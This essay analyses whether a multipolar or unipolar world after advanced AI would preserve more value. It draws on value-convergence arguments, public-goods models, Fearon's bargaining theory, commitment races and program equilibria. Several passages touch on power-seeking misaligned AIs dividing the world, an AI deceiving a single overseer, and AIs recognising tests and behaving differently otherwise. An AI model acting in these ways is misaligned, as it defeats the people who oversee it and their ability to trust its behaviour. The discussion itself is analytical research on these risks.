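An early agreement would spare the two blocs the need for weapons, but it would not change what either one wants. Replying to the June 2026 poll by Brazilek and colleagues, Ozzie Gooen attributed an expected loss of 90% to people's values, and thought the big question was who would control these worlds. People with poor values might lose as much running one world government as running five separate states.

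This view depends on two claims. The first is that small differences in values make a large difference to how good the future is. Otherwise, a stranger's ideal future would be nearly as good as one's own. The second is that people's values would still differ after they had thought hard and taken good advice. If everyone came to want the same thing, the future would be about as good under one ruler as under many.

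### Why a great future may be a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the first claim. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, and argue that few of the futures humanity might drift into would qualify. Even their common-sense utopia of happy, free people could contain mistakes its inhabitants never notice. If the inhabitants own digital minds the way people own software today, most minds may live far worse than they could. If digital minds can vote instead, they may soon outnumber everyone else and run society, which would be a disaster in the view of anyone who thinks human values in particular matter.

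Theories of what makes a life go well mostly give the same advice today, because health and money help on any of them. But a very advanced civilisation would have no choice that is safe on every reasonable view. It could fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friends and know nothing, which would be close to ideal if only conscious experience counts, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge count too. Some environmentalists might want most of the reachable cosmos to stay a nature reserve, which others would consider an enormous waste.

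In a rough model by Moorhouse and MacAskill, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more. Measured against a benchmark of 0.48, about four in five futures lose more than 90% of the value, even though the model includes no competition between powers.

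Whether the five factors are independent matters less than whether they multiply. If they all rise and fall together, because a wise society gets everything right and a foolish one gets everything wrong, 63% of futures still lose more than 90% of their potential value. If the factors add up instead of multiplying, almost none do. The claim that the target is narrow therefore depends on whether one serious flaw can spoil everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the analogy of a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. That life may be closer to an average one than to the best one. The analogy makes it plausible that a single flaw could cause a large loss, but hardly a loss of 90%.

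### Whether superhuman advice would bring agreement

A narrow target is easier to hit if everyone aims at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would aim at the good. Most of those with power would have to converge on the correct moral view and care enough to act on it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably reach that view and act on it under good conditions.

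People today agree on a lot, but mainly on things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of these, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and they may differ greatly about that. Slight differences in values can matter more the further people pursue them, just as two people who set out in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

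Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did well economically, and this advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Many victims of injustice also won their rights by protesting. Chickens cannot organise protests, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Engineers could likewise design digital minds that never complain, however badly they are treated.

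Superhuman advisers would help by removing factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause much of today's disagreement. Each person might have AI systems simulate billions of ways they could reflect, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But people would have to want the results. Politicians now pick advisers who share their outlook. They ask these advisers how to carry it out and seldom ask whether it is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. Even if this person suspects that after endless reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, they will probably still buy the present.

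Wealth might make people more generous, since someone whose personal wants are satisfied could spend most of a vast fortune on doing good, even if they only weakly wished to. Billionaires do not yet do this. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants may also have no limit. A person could want twice as many galaxies simply to own them, or always want one more monument than a rival has.

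### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, careful reasoners could converge on these truths, but the truths might be strange and unwelcome. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe a moral claim without feeling some motivation to act on it. If so, people might avoid learning moral truths that would demand a lot of them, as some avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. Other philosophers think people can believe a moral claim without being motivated to act on it, in which case everyone could learn the truth and ignore it.

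Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. On one common version, it is good for a person to promote whatever they would want after an ideal process of reflection. This brings morality much closer to what people already want, but removes the reason to expect different people to reach the same conclusions. Each person must decide which intuitions to keep, how much simplicity matters and how far to depart from their present views.

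Even nearly complete agreement about values might not be enough. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. To agree on how to use a galaxy, they must also agree on which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. If no fact settles which experience is best, they are unlikely to choose the same one, and each may consider the other's galaxy almost worthless.

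Many people believe that humans would converge with each other after enough reflection, but not with AIs or aliens. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument makes this less plausible. If the target is so narrow, similar brains are not enough to lead two people to it. Either something about the world leads all kinds of minds to the same view, or even humans will keep disagreeing. In both cases, putting a human in charge instead of an AI would protect less value than people usually assume. This conclusion depends on the target being very narrow, so someone who would be happy with any free and prosperous human society can reject it.

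Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the conclusion that, if humans will not converge, everyone should seek as much power as possible for their own values. A person who holds a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold ends up with only about a ten-millionth. They allow the future to be worth ten times that share, which makes the gain about a millionth of the value of the best future. If minds do converge, and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best, someone who raises humanity's chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point achieves the same gain. They think a person can do better than that without seeking power. The comparison may come out differently for the head of a leading AI company, who starts with far more than a billionth of all power.

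### The estimate of 5 to 10%

According to Forethought, MacAskill estimated in his book *What We Owe the Future* that a surviving future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value. The case for convergence and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This estimate is a considered judgement rather than the output of a model.

The estimate is also an average, so it does not determine how likely a loss above 90% is. Suppose every future is either great, worth 0.9, or nearly worthless, worth 0.01. An average of 7.5% then means a 7% chance of a great future and a 93% chance of losing more than 90%. If every future is instead worth either 0.2 or nothing, the same average means only a 62% chance of such a loss. Two people who share MacAskill's estimate could therefore vote differently in the poll, even if they both expect competition to make no difference.

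A low percentage can also make a future sound bleaker than it is. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the present, with real joy and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a great future to a small island that a ship must find. A reader in the same thread questioned whether to aim for the island, since society will probably miss it, and preferred to improve the ship as it drifts through better and worse waters. On that approach, a multipolar world should be compared with the worlds people could realistically have instead.

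### What a share of the future is worth

That comparison depends heavily on whether a person's values are linear or bounded. Suppose someone is sure to control a certain share of all resources in a multipolar world. The alternative is a gamble in which a single ruler takes everything, and this ruler may or may not have exactly their values. For now, assume that resources under anyone else's control are worth nothing to them. With linear values, 1% of the resources is worth 1% of the best outcome. With bounded values it may be worth most of it. As an illustration, this curve gives 80% of the value for the first 1% of resources:

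value = 1.0025 × share ÷ (share + 0.0025).

| Sure share of resources | Value if linear | Value if bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 1% | 1% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% |

The gamble is as good as the sure share when the chance of getting the right ruler equals that share's value in the table. With 1% of the resources, a person with these bounded values should gamble only if that chance is above 80%, while a person with linear values should gamble if it is above 1%.

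If a hundred equally strong groups would each have a one in a hundred chance of supplying the ruler, people with linear values have no reason to prefer a world with one ruler to a world shared among the groups, or the reverse. This holds even if they see some value in what the other groups do, because they can expect the same amount of it in both worlds. The number of powers then makes no difference to them, and Gooen's position is correct, provided that rivals waste nothing and do not trade.

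Waste and trade make the number of powers matter again. In the two-bloc example, peaceful division is worth 55 to A, so A should gamble on a single ruler only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If the blocs must keep using up a tenth of all resources to guard the peace, division is worth 49.5 and the threshold falls to 44%. If they instead find the hybrid use of resources that is worth 0.8 per unit to each, the threshold rises to 78%.

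Trade may also increase the share of resources that people with linear values control. People with bounded values care little about distant galaxies once they have enough, so they should sell them cheaply to those who always want more. The outcome then depends on how common the right values are among people with linear values. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists are ten times as common in that group as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist and everyone starts equally rich, altruists might end up with about 1% of the resources instead of 0.1%. The altruists would still have to agree with each other, and great wealth might give many more people unlimited wants, which would shrink the altruists' share again.

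Bounded values do not always make a share as satisfying as the table suggests. Some people think the value of the universe as a whole has a ceiling. If a vast number of alien civilisations exist elsewhere, humanity can change that total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so these people should act as if their values were linear. The ceiling makes a difference only if it applies to the value humanity itself adds.

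Even then, the person may count good and bad things separately, with a limit on each. Suppose that one solar system full of flourishing gets at least halfway to the upper limit, and that suffering counts just as heavily in the other direction. A civilisation that fills every reachable galaxy but contains one solar system's worth of suffering then loses at least half of the possible value. Someone with this view cannot be content with their own share going well, because so much depends on what everyone else does with theirs. Threats between powers are especially dangerous on this view.

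### A realistic unipolar world

A single power would probably start with some good values and some mistakes, rather than being exactly right or useless as the gamble above assumes. The outcome would then depend on whether anyone could correct the mistakes. Bostrom's worry that a bad singleton has no neighbours to learn from applies equally to a well-meaning one. In the poll discussion, Paolo Bova stressed the dangers of races, but he also said that concentrated power could lock in risks that eliminate most of the future's value.

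*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for giving decentralised worlds more attention, lists further dangers of a unipolar world. Large institutions tend to add rules and lose sight of their purpose. If one organisation holds all the power, ruthless people will compete hardest to run it. A single organisation is also a single point of failure, and an AI may be able to deceive it more easily than many independent testers. The transition to a unipolar world could also be dangerous, because nuclear powers might attack first if they believed a rival was about to take over. The essay's list of dangers for multipolar worlds is shorter but serious, and includes the spread of weapons that could threaten civilisation, repeated takeover attempts, and coordination failures that nobody can escape.

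Democracy would not remove the problem of errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a majority could ban goods it merely fails to value, even if a minority values them above everything else. Societies already ban most recreational drugs, and a future society might ban some new kind of experience as unnatural. Voters may also choose a policy to show loyalty to their group, with little thought about whether it is right.

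Having several powers makes a complete ban less likely. If a government has an 80% chance of banning some valuable activity, there is a 20% chance that a single world government allows it. With five governments that decide independently, the chance that at least one allows it is 67%. This is a large improvement for someone with bounded values, who needs the activity to flourish in only one place. Someone with linear values gains nothing, because on average the activity is legal in a fifth of the world either way.

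Having several governments also makes it more likely that at least one will permit something terrible. If each of five governments has an independent 80% chance of banning the torture of digital minds, there is a 67% chance that at least one will permit it. A world government could ban it everywhere or allow it everywhere. People who care most about preventing the worst things therefore have more reason to want worldwide rules than people who care most about preserving some of the best things. A treaty that banned only torture could serve both groups, but it would need enforcement across borders.

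### The case for unification

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on coordination problems, and one of these concerns values directly. Most people may care a lot about private projects and only slightly about something they all consider good, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. No one would then put resources into the shared good on their own, although everyone might be better off if they all did.

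Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with a world of 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Everyone wants basic comforts, but cares less about each further dollar spent on them. They also want private luxuries, such as simulated copies of themselves, and value each further dollar spent on these as much as the last. They value a dollar spent on the shared good one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on their own luxuries.

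| Who decides | Basic comforts | Private luxuries | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When all 10 billion people contribute together, each dollar that a person gives up brings $10 billion for the shared good, which is worth $2 of luxuries to that person. They all gain by giving up luxuries entirely. A lone ruler has no one to match each dollar, so the ruler spends nothing on the shared good. In this case, it therefore helps to have many people with a say and something that makes them all contribute, while unification under one person doesn't help.

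Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could fund shared goods. If a contract requires everyone's signature, one refusal blocks it. If it requires only 90%, each person can hope that the others will pay. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about a shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours wide distribution of power under one or a few governments that can collect taxes.

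Whether one government would do better than several depends on how many states there are and how much more people value luxuries than the shared good. If the 10 billion people were split into five equal states, each dollar of tax per person within one state would raise only $2 billion for the shared good. That is worth 40 cents of luxuries, so no state would fund it alone. A treaty among all five would work, but any three states would still gain by paying if the other two dropped out, and each state would rather be one of the two. A world government would remove the temptation to drop out. If people instead valued luxuries only a million times as much as the shared good, every state would fund it without a treaty. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat less so, which suggests that a handful of large states would often be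 enough.

These results also depend on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that continues, coordination will not make them give more. If people are quickly satisfied with their private luxuries, a single ruler may spend more on the shared good than billions of people who cannot coordinate, because satisfying one person takes fewer resources. The good that people agree on may also be worthless or harmful, as it would be if they united to punish wrongdoers excessively.

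Unification may also happen whether or not anyone favours it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI, an AI roughly as capable as humans across the board, decides whom that AI obeys. If the AI soon improves itself into a superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, even if it began as a research programme. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government would probably step in.

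MacAskill and Hadshar ask which kind of project would be least bad if it became a world government, without claiming that a world government would be best. They prefer a coalition of democracies to a single country, so that members can resist one that turns authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, so that none could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill also discusses why such a coalition would be safer than any single actor.

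They do not think the coalition has to include everyone. Going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Wider membership might also increase the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

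This is probably the most attractive version of unification, but it relies on the coalition to keep its promises. Once the coalition could disarm everyone else, no outsider could make it renegotiate on schedule. Its members could still check each other, as long as none of them controlled the AI alone. Excluded countries might also steal the AI or attack before the project finished, so MacAskill and Hadshar want to offer them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

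### Whether a multipolar world could survive misaligned AI

A multipolar world has a further advantage if power is held by AI systems themselves, rather than by people or AI systems that serve them, and many of those systems have bad goals. In a draft on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new power-seeking AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is safer in the second case, because its allies could protect it or join coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

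For someone with linear values, a sure tenth of the resources is worth no more than a 10% chance of all of them. Having several AIs is an advantage for people who mainly want humanity to survive and live well, which may take only a small share. The advantage also depends on the number of AIs. If each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 41% with five AIs and 88% with about twenty. But having many AIs brings other dangers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could survive several superintelligences under human control only if there are very few of them, such as a handful run by different governments.

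These figures assume that each AI turns out well or badly independently of the rest. If developers train their systems in similar ways, or copy one successful model, the systems may all share the same flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, so having many of them gives no protection. Even if a tenth of the AIs were aligned, they might not be able to help if the rest decided to divide the world among themselves.

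Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see long wars between AIs as the main threat to their conclusion, because humans could die as bystanders. They accept that if such conflict is likely enough, it could be safer to take the risk of a single AI once. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving the start of a multipolar world, and that wars then carry a 2% risk of extinction each decade. After about 890 years, its chance of survival would fall below the 10% chance it had under a single AI. That may be long enough for the people alive at the start, but on the timescale of settling galaxies, a multipolar world is safer only if its powers learn to keep the peace almost perfectly.

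## Whether capable negotiators reach efficient agreements

The survivors of a war could have agreed beforehand to whatever division they end up with, and destroyed nothing. But economists and political scientists have described situations in which perfectly rational parties, with unlimited time to talk, still miss deals that would benefit both, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that negotiators will avoid war or other waste.

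### What private information costs

Suppose a seller owns an object that a buyer might value more. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The seller has a reason to overstate their value and the buyer has a reason to understate theirs, so they sometimes hold out for a better price and lose a deal that would have benefited both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) proved that, under certain conditions, no bargaining procedure produces a trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof assumes that the two valuations are independent, that each could fall anywhere within a known range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit, that either can refuse to take part, and that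 no outsider subsidises the deal.

The theorem covers all possible rules of bargaining. For any rules, one can imagine a mediator who asks both parties for their true valuations and then bargains for them exactly as they would have done. Neither party would gain by lying to this mediator, because it already bargains as they would, so it is enough to study mediators to whom both parties have reason to tell the truth. A buyer with a high valuation must then get enough profit not to pretend to have a low one, and a seller with a low cost must get enough not to pretend to have a high one. If the mediator arranges every worthwhile trade, these profits add up to more than the trades are worth.

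In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With full information, the two would trade whenever the value exceeded the cost, for an average gain of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible mechanism produces a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Since a gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, the average gain is

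∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64.

This is about 84% of 1/6. It can be achieved by a simple game in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way, but these are the least valuable ones, so only 16% of the gains are lost.

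Smarter negotiators could not improve on the 84%, because the theorem assumes perfect reasoning and, like the Coase theorem, no transaction costs. The loss is still far below 90%. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the parties lose at most half of the possible gains to private information whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that the loss can disappear entirely if the parties dislike risk enough.

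The theorem also applies only when the parties are unsure whether there is anything to gain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes this condition when restating the theorem. The condition matters for great powers because the gains from avoiding an arms race may be obvious. In the two-bloc example, an even, peaceful split is worth 55 to each bloc, so both would accept it even if each privately expected anything up to 50 from rivalry. But one of them may gamble on getting more than an even split.

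### Why rational states fight

The political scientist James Fearon studied this kind of gamble in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He imagines two states that can divide $100 or fight over it. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, but war costs each of them $20, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. Fearon considers three reasons rational states might still fail to agree on one: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

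Private information leads to war when one side demands too much because it doesn't know what the other will accept. Suppose war would cost A $20, but A knows only that it would cost B between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely. B would certainly accept if A demanded $50. If A demands $60, B fights whenever war would cost it less than $10, which gives a 25% chance of war. A rational A takes that risk because demanding $60 gets it $52.50 on average, the most any demand can get. The average loss to war is a modest $6.25 out of $100. If war would cost A $40 or more, A would demand only $50 and take no risk.

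Talking does not help, because B would say it had little to lose from war whether or not that was true. Fearon proves that in a model like this one, adding a round of free communication changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. Faster or more eloquent negotiators would therefore make no difference unless they could also prove what they said.

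Indivisible stakes are the least convincing of the three explanations. Even when states cannot divide something, such as a throne, they can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. For example, two states could toss a coin for the throne, but the loser might then fight anyway.

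Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders whose wars hurt others but not themselves, although he considers both important in practice. He also doubts that private information explains most disagreements about military strength. If it did, leaders facing a tough opponent would conclude that it was stronger than they had thought, and Fearon knows of no clear case of this. Some leaders may instead misjudge complicated evidence. Capable AI advisers could prevent wars that start this way, so intelligence would remove some of the waste, even if not all.

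### When power is about to shift

Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides know everything. Suppose A is rising and B is declining. The present period is worth 1 and the future is worth 10. B would win a war now with probability 0.5 but a later war with probability only 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on.

Fighting now gives B 5.5 minus its losses from the war. If B keeps the peace, A can give it the whole present period, worth 1. Later, B can expect only about a tenth of the future, also worth 1, because A will have no reason to offer more than B could win by fighting then. Peace therefore gives B at most about 2, so B fights unless its losses from the war would exceed 3.5. A would promise B half of the future to prevent this, but nobody could enforce that promise once A was stronger.

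B may fight now at an even higher cost if A would later take all it can. When war costs B more than 1, B would lose by fighting later, so A could safely take the entire future. Peace would then be worth only 1 to B, and B would fight now unless war cost it more than 4.5.

These thresholds limit only B's losses from such a war, since B ignores A's losses. If war instead destroys the same fraction f of everything, whoever wins, B expects 5.5 × (1 − f) from fighting. This is more than 2 as long as f is below 64%. If A would later take all it could, the limit is 78%. In this example, a rational B would not start a war that destroyed 90% of the value, because even a poor peace would be better for B.

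The limit almost disappears when the future is much larger than the present and B would be helpless later. If the future is worth 1,000 and B's later chance of winning is zero, peace gives B at most 1. B would fight even if it expected the war to destroy 99.8% of everything. A race to superintelligence could look like this to a power that wants as many galaxies as possible. A power with modest wants would have less reason to fight, but only if it could trust the winner to leave it something.

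*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this race. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. Other countries could not then enforce any earlier agreement, so they might attack before the leader finished developing it.

A rising power can reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. European states did this in the age of balance-of-power politics, when a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. If A in the example could keep B's later chance of winning at 0.4, B could get as much as 5 from peace and would fight only if its losses from fighting were below 0.5. A leading AI power might also share its best systems or wait for others to catch up.

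A first-strike advantage creates a commitment problem even without any long-term shift. Suppose whoever attacks first wins the $100 with probability 0.8, at a cost of $20. Each state then expects to gain $60 by attacking first, so each needs at least $60 from a peaceful split, and $100 is not enough for both. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare and that first-strike advantages mostly worsen other problems by leaving fewer divisions that both sides would keep to.

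### Commitment races

States in these examples fight because they cannot bind themselves, but being able to do so creates a different danger, as the game of Chicken shows. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws their steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and can still steer. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

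In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that advanced AI systems could rush to bind themselves in this way. An AI might do so by rewriting its own code, which would be far more reliable than a human vow. The AIs would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing early, while the others can still adapt to its commitment.

Suppose each of the two blocs can secretly bind itself to accept nothing less than 65 points. If only one does so, the other gives in and gets 45. If both do so, they can't reach a deal, and each gets the 11 points of open rivalry. In the equilibrium where both blocs are equally likely to commit, each does so with probability 10/44, or 23%. Both commit about 5% of the time, and the average loss is 4% of the value of peaceful division. If the blocs can instead bind themselves to demand 90, each does so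 80% of the time, and the average loss is 51%. The loss therefore depends on how much the blocs can commit to demand.

Even commitments to fairness can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies, but define a fair share by slightly different formulas. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war. In the version of the two-bloc example where A has better weapons, the Nash solution gives A 65 points and B 45. If A insists on this and B has committed to accepting no less than an even split of 55 each, A gets 31 and B gets 11. Together they lose 68 of the 110 points, although neither tried to exploit the other.

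Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit comes early, when an AI may not yet be wise enough to see the danger. He is not certain that the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the writer found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

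The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains why superhuman bargaining skill may not be enough to reach efficient agreements. Two negotiators who disagree about fairness could look for a rule to settle the matter, but each possible rule favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. They would face the same problem in agreeing on initial beliefs, such as how likely a rival is to be bluffing. Even if both sides' beliefs are reasonable, they may still misread each other.

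Human standards of fairness seem to depend on upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48% of the sum, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Separately trained AI systems might differ in a similar way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants developers to make their systems compatible in advance, or to build a single system together. It thinks today's developers may find this easier than their AIs would, because they do not yet know which rule would favour them. It accepts that advanced AIs might be reasonable enough to agree on a rule themselves, but sees no guarantee that training would produce such AIs.

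### Verification and disclosure

If B could prove what a war would cost it, A would not have to guess. In the example with $100, a B that could fight at almost no cost would gladly prove it. A would then suspect that any B that stayed silent had higher costs, so the B with the next-lowest costs would have a reason to prove them too, and so on. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would not apply either, because its traders cannot prove their valuations.

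A side loses more by proving its claims when the information is itself a military asset. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan would have preferred a compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

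The states might solve this by disclosing their forces and plans to an AI inspector that reports only the probability of victory and provably deletes the rest. Both states would have to trust the inspector's security and its model of war, and they would need evidence that the plans were genuine. Even a perfect inspector would not help with a shift of power, because B attacks in that example even though both sides agree on the odds.

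Verifying that rivals keep an agreement is a separate task from negotiating it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, but can hardly tell which algorithms it runs. Transparency could also make a country more willing to attack if it reveals how far ahead a rival is. The essay suggests using better lie detectors to check that leaders intend to keep their treaties, and building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Lie detectors would not prevent an honest leader from changing course or losing office. An AI that refused would be a stronger safeguard, but rivals would have to verify that it would refuse and that its owner could not retrain it.

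### Programs that read each other

AI negotiators might make binding promises without a court if they could read each other's code. Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets players submit computer programs that read each other before they act. As Oesterheld (2018) explains in *Robust program equilibrium*, both players can submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If one player alters the program to cheat, it is no longer an exact copy, so the other program defects. The pair is a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching to a different program.

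This solution is fragile because a single extra space in the code would end the cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate based on mathematical proofs about each other, so their code does not have to match. Programs can also simulate each other, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) find this approach relatively robust as well in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

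*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a proof-based program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. This is surprising because each copy can cooperate only after proving that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the copies would defect.

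Two copies of DUPOC cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then one can prove the statement. A short enough proof that both copies will cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. DUPOC is also safe from exploitation, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

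Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, despite the friendlier-sounding rule, because a proof of defection is self-fulfilling in the same way. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. In the proof system they use, the two programs are mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so they must do opposite things. No program can exploit DUPOC, so it defects, while CUPOD cooperates and gets the worst result. The proof-checking software Lean confirmed the argument.

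Transparent agents can therefore do badly by giving their rivals the benefit of the doubt. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt rules like DUPOC's before revealing their inner workings.

All this requires programs that others can understand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid class names that hinted at the strategy's behavior, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

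These were ordinary programs, but the negotiators will probably be huge neural networks. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) compares the hope that they could read each other's code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Two AIs could avoid having to read each other by handing the decision to a simple program that both can check. For a promise about weapons, that program would have to control the weapons, and each side would have to be sure that the other had no more elsewhere.

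Partial transparency may achieve nothing. Duclaux and colleagues consider two players who can each switch to any action without changing what the other observes. If neither chooses its program at random, they can sustain only the outcomes they could have sustained with no transparency. Testing a rival's AI is therefore useless if the AI can recognise the tests and behave differently the rest of the time.

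Reading each other's code also would not settle which deal the blocs make. Cooper and colleagues credit Tennenholtz with a "folk theorem", a game theory result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. Programs could enforce a 90–20 division between the blocs as well as an even one, and each bloc could try to be the first to publish a program that accepts only the division it prefers.

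### Merging goals

Wei Dai has suggested that AIs might not need to make deals, because they could merge instead. In *trade or merge?*, an email to a discussion list, Dai (2008) compared AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each will miss opportunities the other knows about. Merging avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder for the owners to ensure that managers and staff serve their interests. AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers it likely that AIs will coordinate much more easily than humans can, for example by merging.

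A complete merger would solve the problem of shifting power. Once A and B had transferred all their forces to a joint AI, A could not grow stronger later and break its promise. The transfer would be risky, since whichever side handed over its weapons first would be defenseless against the other. The two could build the joint AI at a site they both monitored and transfer control in small steps, so that neither could gain much by stopping halfway. Each would still need to verify that the other was not hiding some of its forces.

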